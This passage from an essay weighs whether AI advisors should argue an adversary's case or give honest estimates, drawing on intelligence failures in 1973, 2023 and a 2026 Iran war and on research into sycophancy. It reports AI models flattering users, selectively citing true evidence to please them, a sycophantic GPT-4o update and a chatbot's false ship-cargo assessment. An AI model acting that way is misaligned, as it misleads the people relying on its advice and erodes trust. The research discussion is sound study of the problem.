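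The trouble with Team B came from its sponsors, who influenced the result by choosing the challengers and the question. Its members largely believed what they wrote. A sponsor could influence an AI red team with only a sentence or two of instructions. An official who wanted a bigger defence budget could tell the model to play a government bent on expansion, while one who wanted a treaty could tell it to play a government afraid of attack. Either official could then present the result as a machine's neutral account of the adversary.

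Readers can catch some of this if they see the instructions and someone runs the exercise with rival assumptions. Asking for the model's own estimate also helps, because it gives the official less room to dictate the conclusion. But a leading question can still influence a sycophantic model's estimate, so developers' rules for their models matter.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

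Both companies publish a document describing how their models should behave. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the character Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, and Anthropic uses it in training them. Under its honesty standard, the model should "basically never directly lie or actively deceive anyone". The standard also covers calibration and avoiding epistemic cowardice, that is, giving vague or noncommittal answers to escape controversy. An advisor that met this standard would state an unwelcome probability clearly.

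The same rules allow an AI to argue a position it has been assigned. In *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz gives playing devil's advocate or another character as an example of what Anthropic calls "performative assertions", which don't count as lies because both parties understand that they are not the speaker's own view.

OpenAI rewrote the Model Spec, its rulebook for model behavior, on 29 October 2026. Under the new version, a model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear, and should approach questions objectively unless someone asks it to take a side (Constantin, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, 2026). *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes the honesty rule as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Users and developers may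 explicitly request a particular viewpoint, but the model should not adopt one by guessing what they would like (林, *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理*, 2026).

Requiring an explicit request separates arguing an adversary's case from sycophancy. An officer who types "argue this as Sadat would" has asked for a role, but one who merely sounds sure that Egypt will not attack has not, and the model should still answer objectively. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's system of defaults already made this distinction (OpenAI, 2025). A user or developer can override its "user-level" defaults only explicitly, while hints in the conversation can override its "guidelines". According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), an August 2026 update also clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, which would help with a question such as "Why has Egypt decided not to fight?"

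OpenAI's new Model Spec is also a reason against having an advisor argue the other side without telling its user. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may raise consequences that the user has overlooked, but should not substitute its judgment for theirs. An AI advisor that thought a commander overconfident and quietly overstated the dangers to compensate would break this rule. It would have to tell the commander that the plan looked too risky and explain why.

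Publishing rules for a model does not guarantee that it will follow them. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of its main models, and the update made it excessively sycophantic, although the Spec discouraged sycophancy. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow their developers' specifications, quotes OpenAI's explanation that training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed to the problem. OpenAI also admits that its current models do not yet fully follow the new Spec.

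Anthropic measured sycophancy in conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance, using an automatic classifier that looked for traits such as willingness to push back and praise in proportion to merit. According to figures quoted by Willison (2026), it found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. These figures don't measure sycophancy in military advice, but the variation is a reason to test an advisor on the decisions it will be used for, because a low average can hide a subject on which it is often sycophantic.

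Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026) records that on the day OpenAI published the new Spec, it updated GPT-6 in its chat product to use less flattering language, mainly for people on its free and cheapest plans. Less flattery could make an advisor more pleasant for a serious user, but a model can stop complimenting users and still agree with a bad plan.

The assigned role has one practical advantage when a model is sycophantic. If a user asks for the opposing case, the model can please them by providing it. If the same user asks for an honest estimate, the model may shift it towards the user's view, and the user may be unable to tell. Supporters of the honest estimate can reply that in some experiments, ordinary AI advice moderated people's choices without any assigned role. But their position still depends on the model being honest, which is easier for developers to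 specify than to achieve.

### Whether a labelled case is honest

Lying is usually defined as asserting something the speaker believes is false in order to make someone else believe it. A barrister defending a client does not claim to believe the client is innocent, and an actor playing Sadat does not claim to be president of Egypt. An AI advisor that writes "this is the case as Sadat would see it, and I think it 20% likely that he will attack" has deceived nobody, because it has distinguished the argument from its own estimate.

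The label does not excuse everything written under it. An AI playing Sadat may say that Egypt must fight before more American aircraft reach Israel, even if the model thinks this is bad strategy. But if it adds that Sadat told his generals so on a particular day, it has made a factual claim, and the reader will reasonably expect evidence. Guesses about the adversary's beliefs fall between argument and factual claim. The model can't make the adversary's case without them, so it should mark them as guesses. A case can also mislead without stating anything false, if it leaves out the strongest evidence against it and the advisor never supplies that evidence elsewhere.

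I think an advisor can honestly argue the adversary's case if someone openly asked for it, the argument keeps to the facts, and the advisor also gives its own estimate. It is dishonest for the advisor to hide that it is playing a role, or to stay in the role when its user sincerely asks what it thinks.

The managers' worry about weight remains, and a good label only partly answers it. In 1967 the psychologists Edward Jones and Victor Harris had students read essays for or against Fidel Castro and judge what the writers really thought. Even students who were told that the writer had no choice of side judged the writers of pro-Castro essays to be more favourable to Castro than the writers of anti-Castro ones, so they did not discount enough for the assignment.

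A commander who reads a vivid account of the enemy's reasons may do the same and conclude that the advisor expects an attack, even though it gave a probability of 10%. Putting the estimate first might help. Graham's annex would separate the account from the estimate, but there is a risk that nobody would read it.

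## The case that the decision-maker is the problem

Whether an AI advisor argues the adversary's case or gives its own estimate, somebody still has to act on the advice, and sceptics of both designs think most failures happen at this step. They argue that leaders usually have a warning and disregard it when it conflicts with their aims, so a better advisor would change little. According to Just Security's *When Warning Loses to Permission*, the political scientist Richard Betts similarly argued in the 1970s that intelligence agencies often have the facts, and that the breakdown comes later, when a president decides which warnings matter.

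Israel is a good place to test this argument, because its army has long had a permanent devil's advocate.

### Israel's Devil's Advocate Unit

After the surprise attack of October 1973, Israel appointed the Agranat Commission to investigate. The commission mainly blamed a fixed idea about Egypt shared by the army and its intelligence officers. On its recommendation, the army set up a unit to challenge the consensus view. Israelis call it Ipcha Mistabra, after an Aramaic phrase in the Talmud that means roughly "the opposite is more likely". By 2023 the unit had shrunk to "only a handful of staff", according to The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later, Lessons from Israel's October 7 Intelligence Failures*.

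The consensus that year was that Hamas, which governed Gaza, was deterred from attacking Israel. It had stayed out of two rounds of fighting in 2022 and 2023 between Israel and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, and Israeli analysts concluded that Hamas's leaders preferred quiet.

The head of the IDF's Devil's Advocate Unit challenged this view four times in one week, according to The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn*. He sent out notes on 21 and 26 September 2023. He also argued against it in person at military intelligence's annual assessment session on 26 September, and the next day at a weekly debate in front of the head of military intelligence.

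He predicted that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because it saw its situation getting worse. Israel and Saudi Arabia were moving towards normal relations, and the Palestinian Authority, Hamas's rival in the West Bank, was showing signs of recovery. Despite the unit's name, he was making the adversary's case, because he started from what Hamas's leaders feared they would lose by waiting. He was right about at least one motive. Israeli forces later captured minutes of secret Hamas meetings, which list disrupting the Saudi agreement among the reasons to attack.

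His reported warnings did not include a date, a place or a mass invasion. Ten days after the last of them, on 7 October, several thousand Hamas fighters crossed the border in more than 100 places, and the attack killed about 1,200 people. Someone who believed every word of his notes might have prepared for rockets, the only kind of attack that intelligence officers in the army's Gaza Division thought Hamas could carry out.

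Other people had evidence about Hamas's abilities. In April 2022 Israeli military intelligence obtained a Hamas plan, code-named Jericho Walls, for an assault across the border with rockets, drones, paragliders and motorcycles. Shortly before the attack, a soldier who watched the border wrote that Hamas was rehearsing the plan and that it was "no longer just on paper". Senior officers thought Hamas could not carry it out. In the formula that Rezk applied to 1973, perceived threat is capability multiplied by intent. By that formula, an officer who put Hamas's capability close to zero could accept everything the devil's advocate said about its intent and still see little danger.

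The timing of his second note was also unlucky. Some officers in Southern Command, which guards the Gaza border, had expected a limited attack around the Day of Atonement on 24–25 September, and the army reportedly sent extra battalions. When nothing happened, commanders became more confident that deterrence was working. (The army denies that it received warnings at that time.) He repeated his warning on 26 September, perhaps to people who thought they had just had a false alarm.

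The account of his four challenges comes from a letter he wrote on 3 December, after the attack, which Israel's Channel 12 reported. He had an obvious interest in showing that he had spoken up. In the letter he calls the prediction "my central claim", which suggests that he believed it. But his unit exists to disagree, so colleagues who received a note from it could not easily tell whether the dissent was authentic or routine.

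*The Cipher Brief* concludes that intelligence agencies should train all their analysts to challenge assumptions instead of depending on "lone designated contrarians". Such training might have helped the officers who dismissed Jericho Walls, but it would do less for a prime minister who had already heard a warning and did not want to accept it.

### Which warnings leaders hear

Psychologists can explain how people protect a belief from contrary evidence, but that doesn't tell us which beliefs a government will protect. In *Bringing Politics Back In*, Stein, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, argues that leaders' political priorities decide this. Stein thinks those priorities worked in two ways in Israel in 2023.

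Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu discounted warnings that conflicted with his plans. His coalition depended on two far-right parties that wanted to weaken the Supreme Court, and hundreds of thousands of Israelis were protesting against the attempt. On 19 March Brigadier General Amit Sa'ar, the head of research in military intelligence, wrote to Netanyahu that the crisis made Israel look weak and was encouraging Iran, Hezbollah and Hamas to attack, perhaps together. He attached raw intelligence reports. He wrote again on 16 July, and a week later the head of the Shin Bet, the domestic security service, told Netanyahu that war was coming.

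Netanyahu called the warnings exaggerated and kept pressing for the legislation for months. A retired senior official told Stein that Netanyahu also let it be known he expected "detailed information" with any future warning of war.

An advisor who argues the adversary's case will rarely meet that standard. The head of the Devil's Advocate Unit could explain why Hamas might want a war soon, but could not work out a date from Hamas's motives. Military intelligence believed Hamas was deterred, so it had cut back its collection on what Hamas's battalion and brigade commanders intended. This made it harder to find details that might have shown the belief was wrong.

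The same priorities gave ministers no reason to question an estimate that suited them. The far-right parties wanted to expand settlements in the West Bank, and the coalition wanted to prevent a Palestinian state. A quiet Hamas in Gaza, divided from the Palestinian Authority, served both aims. On the morning of the attack, Israel had 21 or 22 battalions in the West Bank, four or five on the Lebanese border, and 400 combat soldiers and a dozen tanks on the border with Gaza.

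Stein concludes that governments have repeatedly tried devil's advocates, who "have failed again and again". Organisational and technical fixes can help "only at the margins", because they do not change what leaders want. An AI advisor would be another technical fix, however its developers built it.

The Israeli evidence supports a weaker conclusion than this. The most specific warnings never reached Netanyahu. Officers say they sent a report on Jericho Walls to his office, but it did not arrive. The night before the attack, military and intelligence chiefs spoke twice by phone about suspicious signs, including hundreds of Israeli SIM cards that Hamas had just activated. They decided the activity was probably an exercise, and nobody told the prime minister. The warnings he had received were general, and he later denied that anyone had warned him specifically of a Hamas attack. Stein accepts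 that political, psychological and organisational causes reinforced one another, and calls the evidence about Netanyahu "admittedly not definitive". A year after the attack, Israel still had no official inquiry.

Stein's own comparison with 1973 also shows that leaders who are willing to listen can still be misled by their advisers. Prime Minister Golda Meir and her defence minister, Moshe Dayan, repeatedly asked why their intelligence chiefs were so sure there would be no war. The head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, reassured them that a secret system for listening to senior officials in Cairo was picking up nothing, but did not tell them that it was switched off.

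The evidence also has the same selection problem as Janis's cases. Historians study the warnings that came before disasters, so nobody can tell from October 2023 alone how often leaders disregard good warnings, or how many bad warnings they would have to act on to avoid missing the good ones.

Even Stein ends the article by arguing that preventing surprise begins with a deep understanding of how the other side sees the world, how it sees us, and what it might do. But Stein expects leaders themselves to want that understanding, which an advisor cannot do for them.

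### The 2026 war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026 and killed its Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, within a day. President Donald Trump's government repeatedly declared victory in the following months. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reported in Newsweek that, nearly nine months after the attack, Khamenei's son led Iran, Iranian forces were still striking American forces in the region, and few oil tankers dared to use the Strait of Hormuz.

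American intelligence had anticipated much of this. Dan Lomas and Matthew Savill collect the leaks in *Missing Intelligence*, written for RUSI, the British defence institute, during a ceasefire in the spring. Weeks before the war, the CIA reportedly judged that hardliners from the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's ideological army, might replace Khamenei. American officials thought Israel's plans to topple the regime were "detached from reality". Military planners had spent decades preparing for Iran to close the strait, but political leaders apparently played down the risk because they expected overwhelming force to prevail.

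People who leak want to have been right, so it helps that Lomas and Savill also look at what the government did. If it had expected Iran to retaliate across the region, it would probably have moved more missile interceptors to the Gulf states first. If it had expected trouble in the strait, it might have targeted the Revolutionary Guard's small attack boats before the regular navy's larger ships.

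Intelligence in the war was thus excellent on targets but had little influence on policy. The CIA reportedly located Khamenei precisely enough to make the opening strike possible, and the president gladly accepted that information. He gave much less weight to the agency's view of what would happen after Khamenei died.

*Just Security* uses the term "permission capture" to describe how sound, available intelligence can lose its influence because a president values the people who make action look easy over those who complicate it. In early February, Netanyahu came to Washington and argued that a quick campaign would shatter Iran's forces and might bring down the regime. John Ratcliffe, the CIA's director, reportedly called the idea of regime change "farcical", and Secretary of State Marco Rubio dismissed it with a profanity. Vice President JD Vance was sceptical about escalation. General Dan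 Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, described the risks but made no recommendation.

The most senior advisers voiced their doubts, so this differs from groupthink, at least among them. A devil's advocate would have added little to a meeting in which the CIA director was already calling the plan's central hope farcical.

*Just Security* rejects the defence that Trump faced contested assessments and made a reasonable bet that failed, because his advisers' language about regime change was so unhedged. That is a fair reply on regime change, but the rest of the advice was less clear. According to *RUSI*, the CIA treated a hardline succession as one possibility and did not predict any outcome with certainty, while Caine gave no view on whether to go ahead. A president could have left those discussions knowing the risks without having heard a plain estimate that the war would probably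 fail. We cannot know whether such an estimate would have changed his mind.

His officials also had reasons to soften bad news. In 2025 the government removed Jeffrey Kruse, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, after a leaked agency assessment contradicted the government's claims about an earlier strike on Iran. According to The Slop, a news site, a former official told *The Atlantic* that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth "strives to tell the president exactly what he wants to hear". The Pentagon's spokesman replied that Hegseth and other leaders give the president the complete picture.

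### Did AI mislead the planners?

Some commentators instead blame sycophantic AI models, which they suggest gave the war's planners predictions of a quick victory. If so, the advisor's design mattered a great deal.

Journalists have documented that American forces used AI widely in the war, mostly to find and process targets. The forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month with the help of the Maven Smart System, a command and intelligence platform that runs on Palantir's software. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that these systems do not address whether more and faster strikes lead to strategic success. He thought leaders had confused the two. By July the head of Central Command, which ran the campaign, was reportedly telling Washington that the list of targets was mostly exhausted.

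Two reports describe uses closer to strategic advice. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) quotes the Wall Street Journal's finding that Central Command had used Anthropic's Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". The Soufan Center (2026), a security research group, places these uses in the period leading up to the strikes, when the results could still have influenced expectations. But the Journal's description does not include what the simulations predicted or whether anyone showed them to the president. George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026) noted on 5 March that the Pentagon had not explained exactly how it was using Claude. Defense One (2026) reported that Anthropic had no way of knowing how the military used its tools, and had learned only afterwards that they had helped to plan the January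 raid on Venezuela.

The other report concerns Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI. *Pentagon AI chief* (Fields, 2026), an article in The Hill, quotes a sworn statement by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer. He listed support for military planning and "red-teaming analysis of adversary positioning" among the uses of the government's version of Grok. This is the closest thing on record to an AI red team in the war. "Positioning" suggests that the model worked on where Iran's forces were or might go, a narrower question than what Iran's leaders wanted. Stanley made the statement to help protect an xAI data centre from a pollution lawsuit, so he had a reason to make Grok sound indispensable.

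None of these accounts describes an AI model that advised for or against the war or forecast an easy victory. Claims that one did are conjecture. Elektrine's *Was the Iran War caused by AI psychosis?* reposts the opening of an article from the website House of Saud, which claims that AI simulations projected the regime's rapid collapse and that AI logistics models predicted the strait would be secured in 12 hours. On another forum, a commenter called Denjin quoted a passage blaming "machines optimised to tell powerful people what they wanted to hear", and pointed out that this was only a hypothesis.

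*In the Iran war, it looks like AI helped with operations*, by Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of today's AI, is more careful. He starts from a diplomat's complaint about American mistakes and presumes that the United States used AI in its strategy. He suggests three reasons why the AI would have done badly: AI models lack a robust understanding of the world, they handle new situations poorly, and they flatter users. He finds it "not altogether difficult to imagine" that senior officials succumbed to the flattery. That is plausible, but Marcus gives no evidence that it happened, and his whole explanation depends on the presumption that the United States used AI.

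The conjectures also contradict each other. In the House of Saud's version, AI promised a quick win. Srivatsan believes that AI produced the unwelcome scenarios and that they sat unread in annexes. According to reporting on the White House, Netanyahu made his pitch to a president who was inclined to accept it. That is enough to explain the optimism, though sycophantic AI may have added to it.

Alex de Waal, a researcher at Tufts University, tried out what an AI advisor might have told the president. In the World Peace Foundation's *Should President Trump Have Consulted Claude on Iran?*, he describes asking Claude for a memo from the National Security Advisor on the possible outcomes of joining an Israeli attack, using only public material from before 27 February. The model took about four minutes. It gave these probabilities:

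| Outcome | Probability in Claude's memo |
|---|---|
| Rapid political collapse in Iran | 10–15% |
| Prolonged regional war | 40–50% |
| Stalemate, with hardliners stronger | 35–45% |
| A deal with parts of the Revolutionary Guard | Near zero |

The memo also warned that Iran would close the Strait of Hormuz without waiting for the military situation to become clear. But de Waal wrote the prompt after the war had begun, and in it he asked for risks and assumed that Iran would retaliate. He checked the dates of the sources, but the model could still have learned about later events in training. A single memo written under these conditions shows that a model can write a sober warning when someone asks for one, but not what the same model would have written for an official who wanted the war.

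If the memo is a fair sample, it supports the sceptics. The CIA and the president's advisers had reportedly already told him something close to its main points, so the memo would have been one more warning of a kind he was setting aside.

The clearest documented failure of AI analysis in the war was a case of decision-makers acting on wrong advice, not of AI flattering a leader. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) relays CNN's account of an analyst at Special Operations Command who asked a chatbot about a Chinese ship's cargo. The chatbot wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, whose familiar format apparently made it look reliable. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were already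 in the air, when officials looked at the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation.

### An advisor that reaches the leader directly

Supporters of an AI advisor can reply that many warnings fail because they never reach the leader. A leader could question a model directly, without waiting for a report to pass through several offices. If Netanyahu had used such a system with access to the army's files, it could have shown him the Jericho Walls plan in 2023.

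But the offices in between also catch mistakes. If the chatbot's report on the Chinese ship had gone straight to a president, nobody would have been able to check the cargo first. An advisor with direct access to a leader would need to show its evidence, so someone else could check it before the leader acted.

An AI advisor can also keep a record of each question and answer. Sa'ar's warnings to Netanyahu are public because he put them in two letters and somebody later filed a freedom of information request. Ten days before the attack, Egypt's intelligence minister reportedly telephoned Netanyahu to warn him that Hamas was planning something terrible. Netanyahu's office denies that the call took place, and without a record outsiders cannot tell whether it did.

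A *Just Security* article proposes that Congress receive a similar record whenever a president uses force. It would include the intelligence agencies' prior judgments, their confidence in them, any dissents, and the assumptions behind the plan for success. An advisor's logs could supply part of this with little extra work. The article concedes that such reforms would not stop a president who is determined to act. A record may even discourage some leaders from asking the advisor, because a later inquiry could find an unwelcome answer.

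Leaders also choose their advisor. Hours before the strikes on Iran, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude. The dispute was about limits Anthropic wanted on surveillance and autonomous weapons, not about unwelcome advice. The military kept using the model because replacing it would take months. Still, the order shows that a government can drop a supplier whose terms it dislikes, and it could do the same to one whose model kept predicting failure. Removing Kruse attracted attention, but few people would notice if an office changed a model's instructions.

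Even if a leader leaves the model unchanged, an official who asks how to make an attack succeed will get a useful answer. A perfectly honest advisor may therefore contribute to a war that it would have called unwise if asked. OpenAI's rules allow a model to point out consequences that the user has overlooked, but the user can ignore the warning.

Rough numbers can illustrate the sceptics' argument. Suppose a leader is about to make a bad decision. There is a 50% chance that the leader consults the advisor, a 60% chance that the advisor then gives a correct warning, and a 10% chance that the leader heeds it. The advisor prevents the mistake 3% of the time. If its developers raise the chance of a correct warning to 90%, that figure rises only to 4.5%. For a leader who heeds half of such warnings, the same improvement raises it from 15% to 22.5%. Better design therefore helps both leaders, but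 it helps the second five times as much.

The people who are open to persuasion may be lower in the hierarchy. The officers who judged Jericho Walls unrealistic had no coalition to hold together, and they could make many decisions about troops and intelligence collection themselves. But even without political pressure, they did not doubt their judgment. When someone asked the general in charge of Southern Command about thousands of fighters breaking through the fence, he reportedly answered that "there is no such scenario".

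## Does AI advice strengthen what its user already believes?

The officers who ruled out a mass attack from Gaza were confident before anyone advised them. An AI advisor that agreed with them might have made them more confident, while one that mentioned the Jericho Walls plan might have made them hesitate. The effect depends partly on how much the model favours its user's views and partly on what people do with its advice. Researchers have measured both and found that models favour their users' views, but in the largest experiment, people who consulted a model moved away from their original views.

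### How training rewards agreement

Developers first train a language model to continue text. They then usually train it on people's preferences through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices by scoring each answer. They then adjust the language model to produce high-scoring answers more often.

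Scores and choices are commonly linked by a formula called the Bradley–Terry model. If answer A has score *a* and answer B has score *b*, the probability that a rater prefers A is

*P*(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*b* − *a*)).

Equal scores give 50%, and the probability rises towards 100% as A's score pulls ahead.

In an invented example, a user wrongly believes that Egypt will not attack. Raters prefer an answer that agrees with the user over one that corrects the mistake in 60% of comparisons. To predict that rate, the reward model must score the agreeing answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

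Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what training on such scores does. In their idealised account, training multiplies the probability of each answer by *e*^(*βr*), where *r* is the answer's score and *β* measures how hard the developer pushes for high scores. The probabilities are then rescaled to add up to 1. With a gap of 0.41, the odds that the model agrees with the mistake grow by a factor of 1.5 for each unit of *β*. If the model agreed 20% of the time beforehand, the results are:

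| Pressure (*β*) | Odds of agreeing multiplied by | How often the model agrees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 20% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 27% |
| 3 | 3.4 | 46% |
| 5 | 7.6 | 65% |

So a mild preference among raters can produce a model that usually endorses the mistake. But a model that agreed only 1% of the time before this training would still agree only about 7% of the time at the highest pressure in the table. Training therefore increases agreement with mistakes most on questions where the model was already unsure, and a model is usually unsure about an adversary's intentions.

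Real raters do seem to prefer answers that match the user's beliefs. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2024 finding by Sharma and colleagues that this preference held even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities. Shapira's team also tested several public reward models on factual questions in which the user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each question, they generated 64 answers that went along with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeable answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions.

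The corrections scored higher on the remaining questions, which were the majority. As the researchers generated more candidate answers and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy rose on the questions where the reward model scored agreement higher and fell on the others. So preference training can make a model more honest on one subject and more sycophantic on another.

These questions had known answers, but raters judging an answer about Sadat's motives would have little to go on except whether it sounded right to them. Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, because that person may hold the mistaken belief the prompt expresses. Their conjecture would fit OpenAI's explanation that users' thumbs-up ratings helped make GPT-4o sycophantic in 2025.

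### True facts and a false impression

An advisor can please its user by choosing which true facts to mention. Invented figures for October 1973 show how much difference this can make. An analyst starts by giving an Egyptian attack a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, and then learns of three signs. Each sign has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the sign is if an attack is coming than if it is not.

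| Sign | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|
| Manoeuvres near the Suez Canal | 1.2 |
| A larger call-up of reservists than in earlier exercises | 2 |
| Soviet families leaving Egypt and Syria | 5 |

The analyst multiplies the starting odds by each ratio in turn. This works only if the signs are independent of one another, both when an attack is coming and when it isn't. All three together give odds of 12 to 9, or a probability of 57%. If an advisor leaves out the Soviet families, every sentence in the briefing is still true, but the odds fall to 2.4 to 9, or 21%. Under Intelligence Community Directive 203, that changes an attack from "likely" to "unlikely".

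The omission would change only some decisions. Under the earlier assumptions, calling up the reserves made sense above a 5% chance of attack, so either estimate would justify it. A more drastic step, such as striking first, might make sense only above 50%, and then omitting the sign would change the decision.

Knowing that an advisor flatters them does not fully protect users. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates conversations between a chatbot and a user who updates beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. The user starts at 50% on a question and states an opinion in each of 100 rounds. Each round, the chatbot sees two pieces of evidence and reports one. When it is being sycophantic, it picks the one that better supports the opinion the user just stated.

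The researchers counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the wrong answer. Among users who didn't suspect sycophancy, a chatbot that could invent evidence caused this most often. But one that reported only true evidence still misled them more often than an impartial chatbot did, even when it was sycophantic in only a tenth of its replies. Users who knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic were misled less often, but they were still vulnerable. The chatbot that reported only true evidence misled them more often than the one that could invent it, probably because selective reporting is harder to detect than fabrication.

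In this simulation the chatbot is the user's only source, but an analyst normally has others. A similar restriction applies to the Princeton experiment on default chatbot replies, reported in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026). The experiment gave 557 people the sequence 2-4-6 and asked them to work out its rule. The rule was that all three numbers were even, but most people guess something narrower, such as numbers that go up by two. In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and their confidence in it, and a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 then gave them another sequence.

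| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from sequences that fit the rule | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| By default, with no instruction on choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 |

A person who guesses that the rule is "goes up by two" and then sees 8-10-12 has learned almost nothing, but the example feels like a successful test. The default chatbot behaved much like the one instructed to confirm the user's guess.

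The random sequences did better than the ones chosen to contradict. An advisor that always contradicts its user is also choosing evidence based on the user's opinion. The puzzle is too artificial to settle whether an advisor should argue the other side, but the result suggests that representative evidence may be more useful than evidence chosen to oppose.

### Approval and disapproval

People also ask AI models about matters that have no hidden rule, such as quarrels with other people. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) tested 11 leading models on requests for personal advice and descriptions of questionable behaviour. The models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In one set of 2,000 posts, members of an online forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong, yet the models took the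 writer's side in 51% of them.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in all. In two of them, participants imagined being in a conflict and read a single reply. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. In each experiment, half the participants got an AI that approved of what they had done, and half got one that disapproved.

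Those who got approval felt more strongly that they were right and were less willing to apologise or make amends. In the live conversations, they rated how right they were about one point higher on a seven-point scale and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined conflicts. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one.

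In an exploratory analysis, Cheng and colleagues found that the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's perspective. If models behave the same way when they advise governments, a leader whose AI advisor agrees with them will also hear less about how the adversary sees things. Sycophancy would then directly encourage mirror-imaging, the assumption that the adversary thinks as the leader does.

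Participants trusted a reply less when they were told it came from an AI than when they believed a human had written it, but it swayed them just as much. They also preferred the approving AI, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. Some called it "objective" or "fair" when it was only repeating their own view.

However, the experiments had no group without advice, and they left out neutral advice because readers tended to take it as approval. A one-point gap could therefore mean that approval made people more self-righteous, that disapproval made them humbler, or both. The experiments show that the direction of an AI's advice influences people, but not whether consulting an ordinary chatbot leaves someone more stubborn than consulting nobody.

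### Thirty decisions, with and without AI

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) set out mainly to make that comparison in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They recruited about 1,500 American adults online and gave each ten decisions from a set of thirty. Participants divided money between savings and a stock fund, estimated a tax bill, decided how much to share with a stranger, or guessed what other players would do.

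Participants read about a decision and stated their leaning, the answer they favoured before receiving advice, such as keeping more money in savings. The researchers then randomly assigned that decision to one of three conditions: no chat, a chat with an ordinary AI model, or a chat with a version instructed to be more sycophantic. Half of the chats used GPT-4o and half used the newer GPT-5.2. The opening message to the model stated the participant's leaning, and most conversations lasted about three minutes. Participants then made their final choice, usually with real money at stake.

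The ordinary model was sycophantic. It gave 63% more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it, and it agreed and flattered more than it disagreed and criticised in all thirty tasks. Even so, it moved people away from their leanings. Without a chat, the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions were 1.03 standard deviations apart (a standard deviation measures how widely choices vary). The chat narrowed this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth.

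The estimates were in this direction in 25 of the 30 tasks, although many were too imprecise to be convincing on their own. Only one task, about how much people would pay for coffee, showed a fairly clear shift in the opposite direction.

Part of the explanation is that someone who already leans one way has probably thought of most of the arguments for that side and few of those against it. Giving 63% more supporting arguments than opposing ones means giving roughly five for every three. If the user already knows four of the five and none of the three, they learn one new reason for their leaning and three against it. An analyst in October 1973 already knew about Egypt's economy, its weak air force and its defeat in 1967. A model that repeated all this and then mentioned the diplomatic stalemate and Egypt's Soviet missiles would have been sycophantic but still useful.

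This is close to the explanation that Conlon and Schwardmann prefer, and the data fit it fairly well. The share of supporting arguments was a better predictor of how much a chat moderated people's choices than agreement or flattery was, so content seems to have mattered more than tone. Longer deliberation did not explain the result.

In one task, three people each had $3 and secretly chose how much to put into a shared fund, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.2 and divided equally. One participant who leaned towards giving little got the ordinary model. The reply included the point that each dollar contributed would return only 40 cents to the giver, but also that the fund would shrink if everyone reasoned that way. The participant gave $1.61. Another participant with the same leaning got the more sycophantic version, was advised to trust their instincts, and gave nothing. These two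 transcripts illustrate the exchanges behind the averages but prove little by themselves.

#### More sycophancy, more confidence

The more sycophantic version had one extra instruction, to help participants "feel confident in the way they're leaning". With it, supporting arguments rose from 62% to 77% of the total. On average, the choices of people who used this version were no closer together than those of people who had no chat, so the added sycophancy cancelled the moderating effect.

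The sycophantic chats changed how confident participants were but had no apparent effect on what they chose. When the researchers asked how sure participants were that the right answer lay on the side they had leaned towards, the more sycophantic version had pushed the two groups apart by 0.12 standard deviations, while the ordinary version had not pushed them apart at all.

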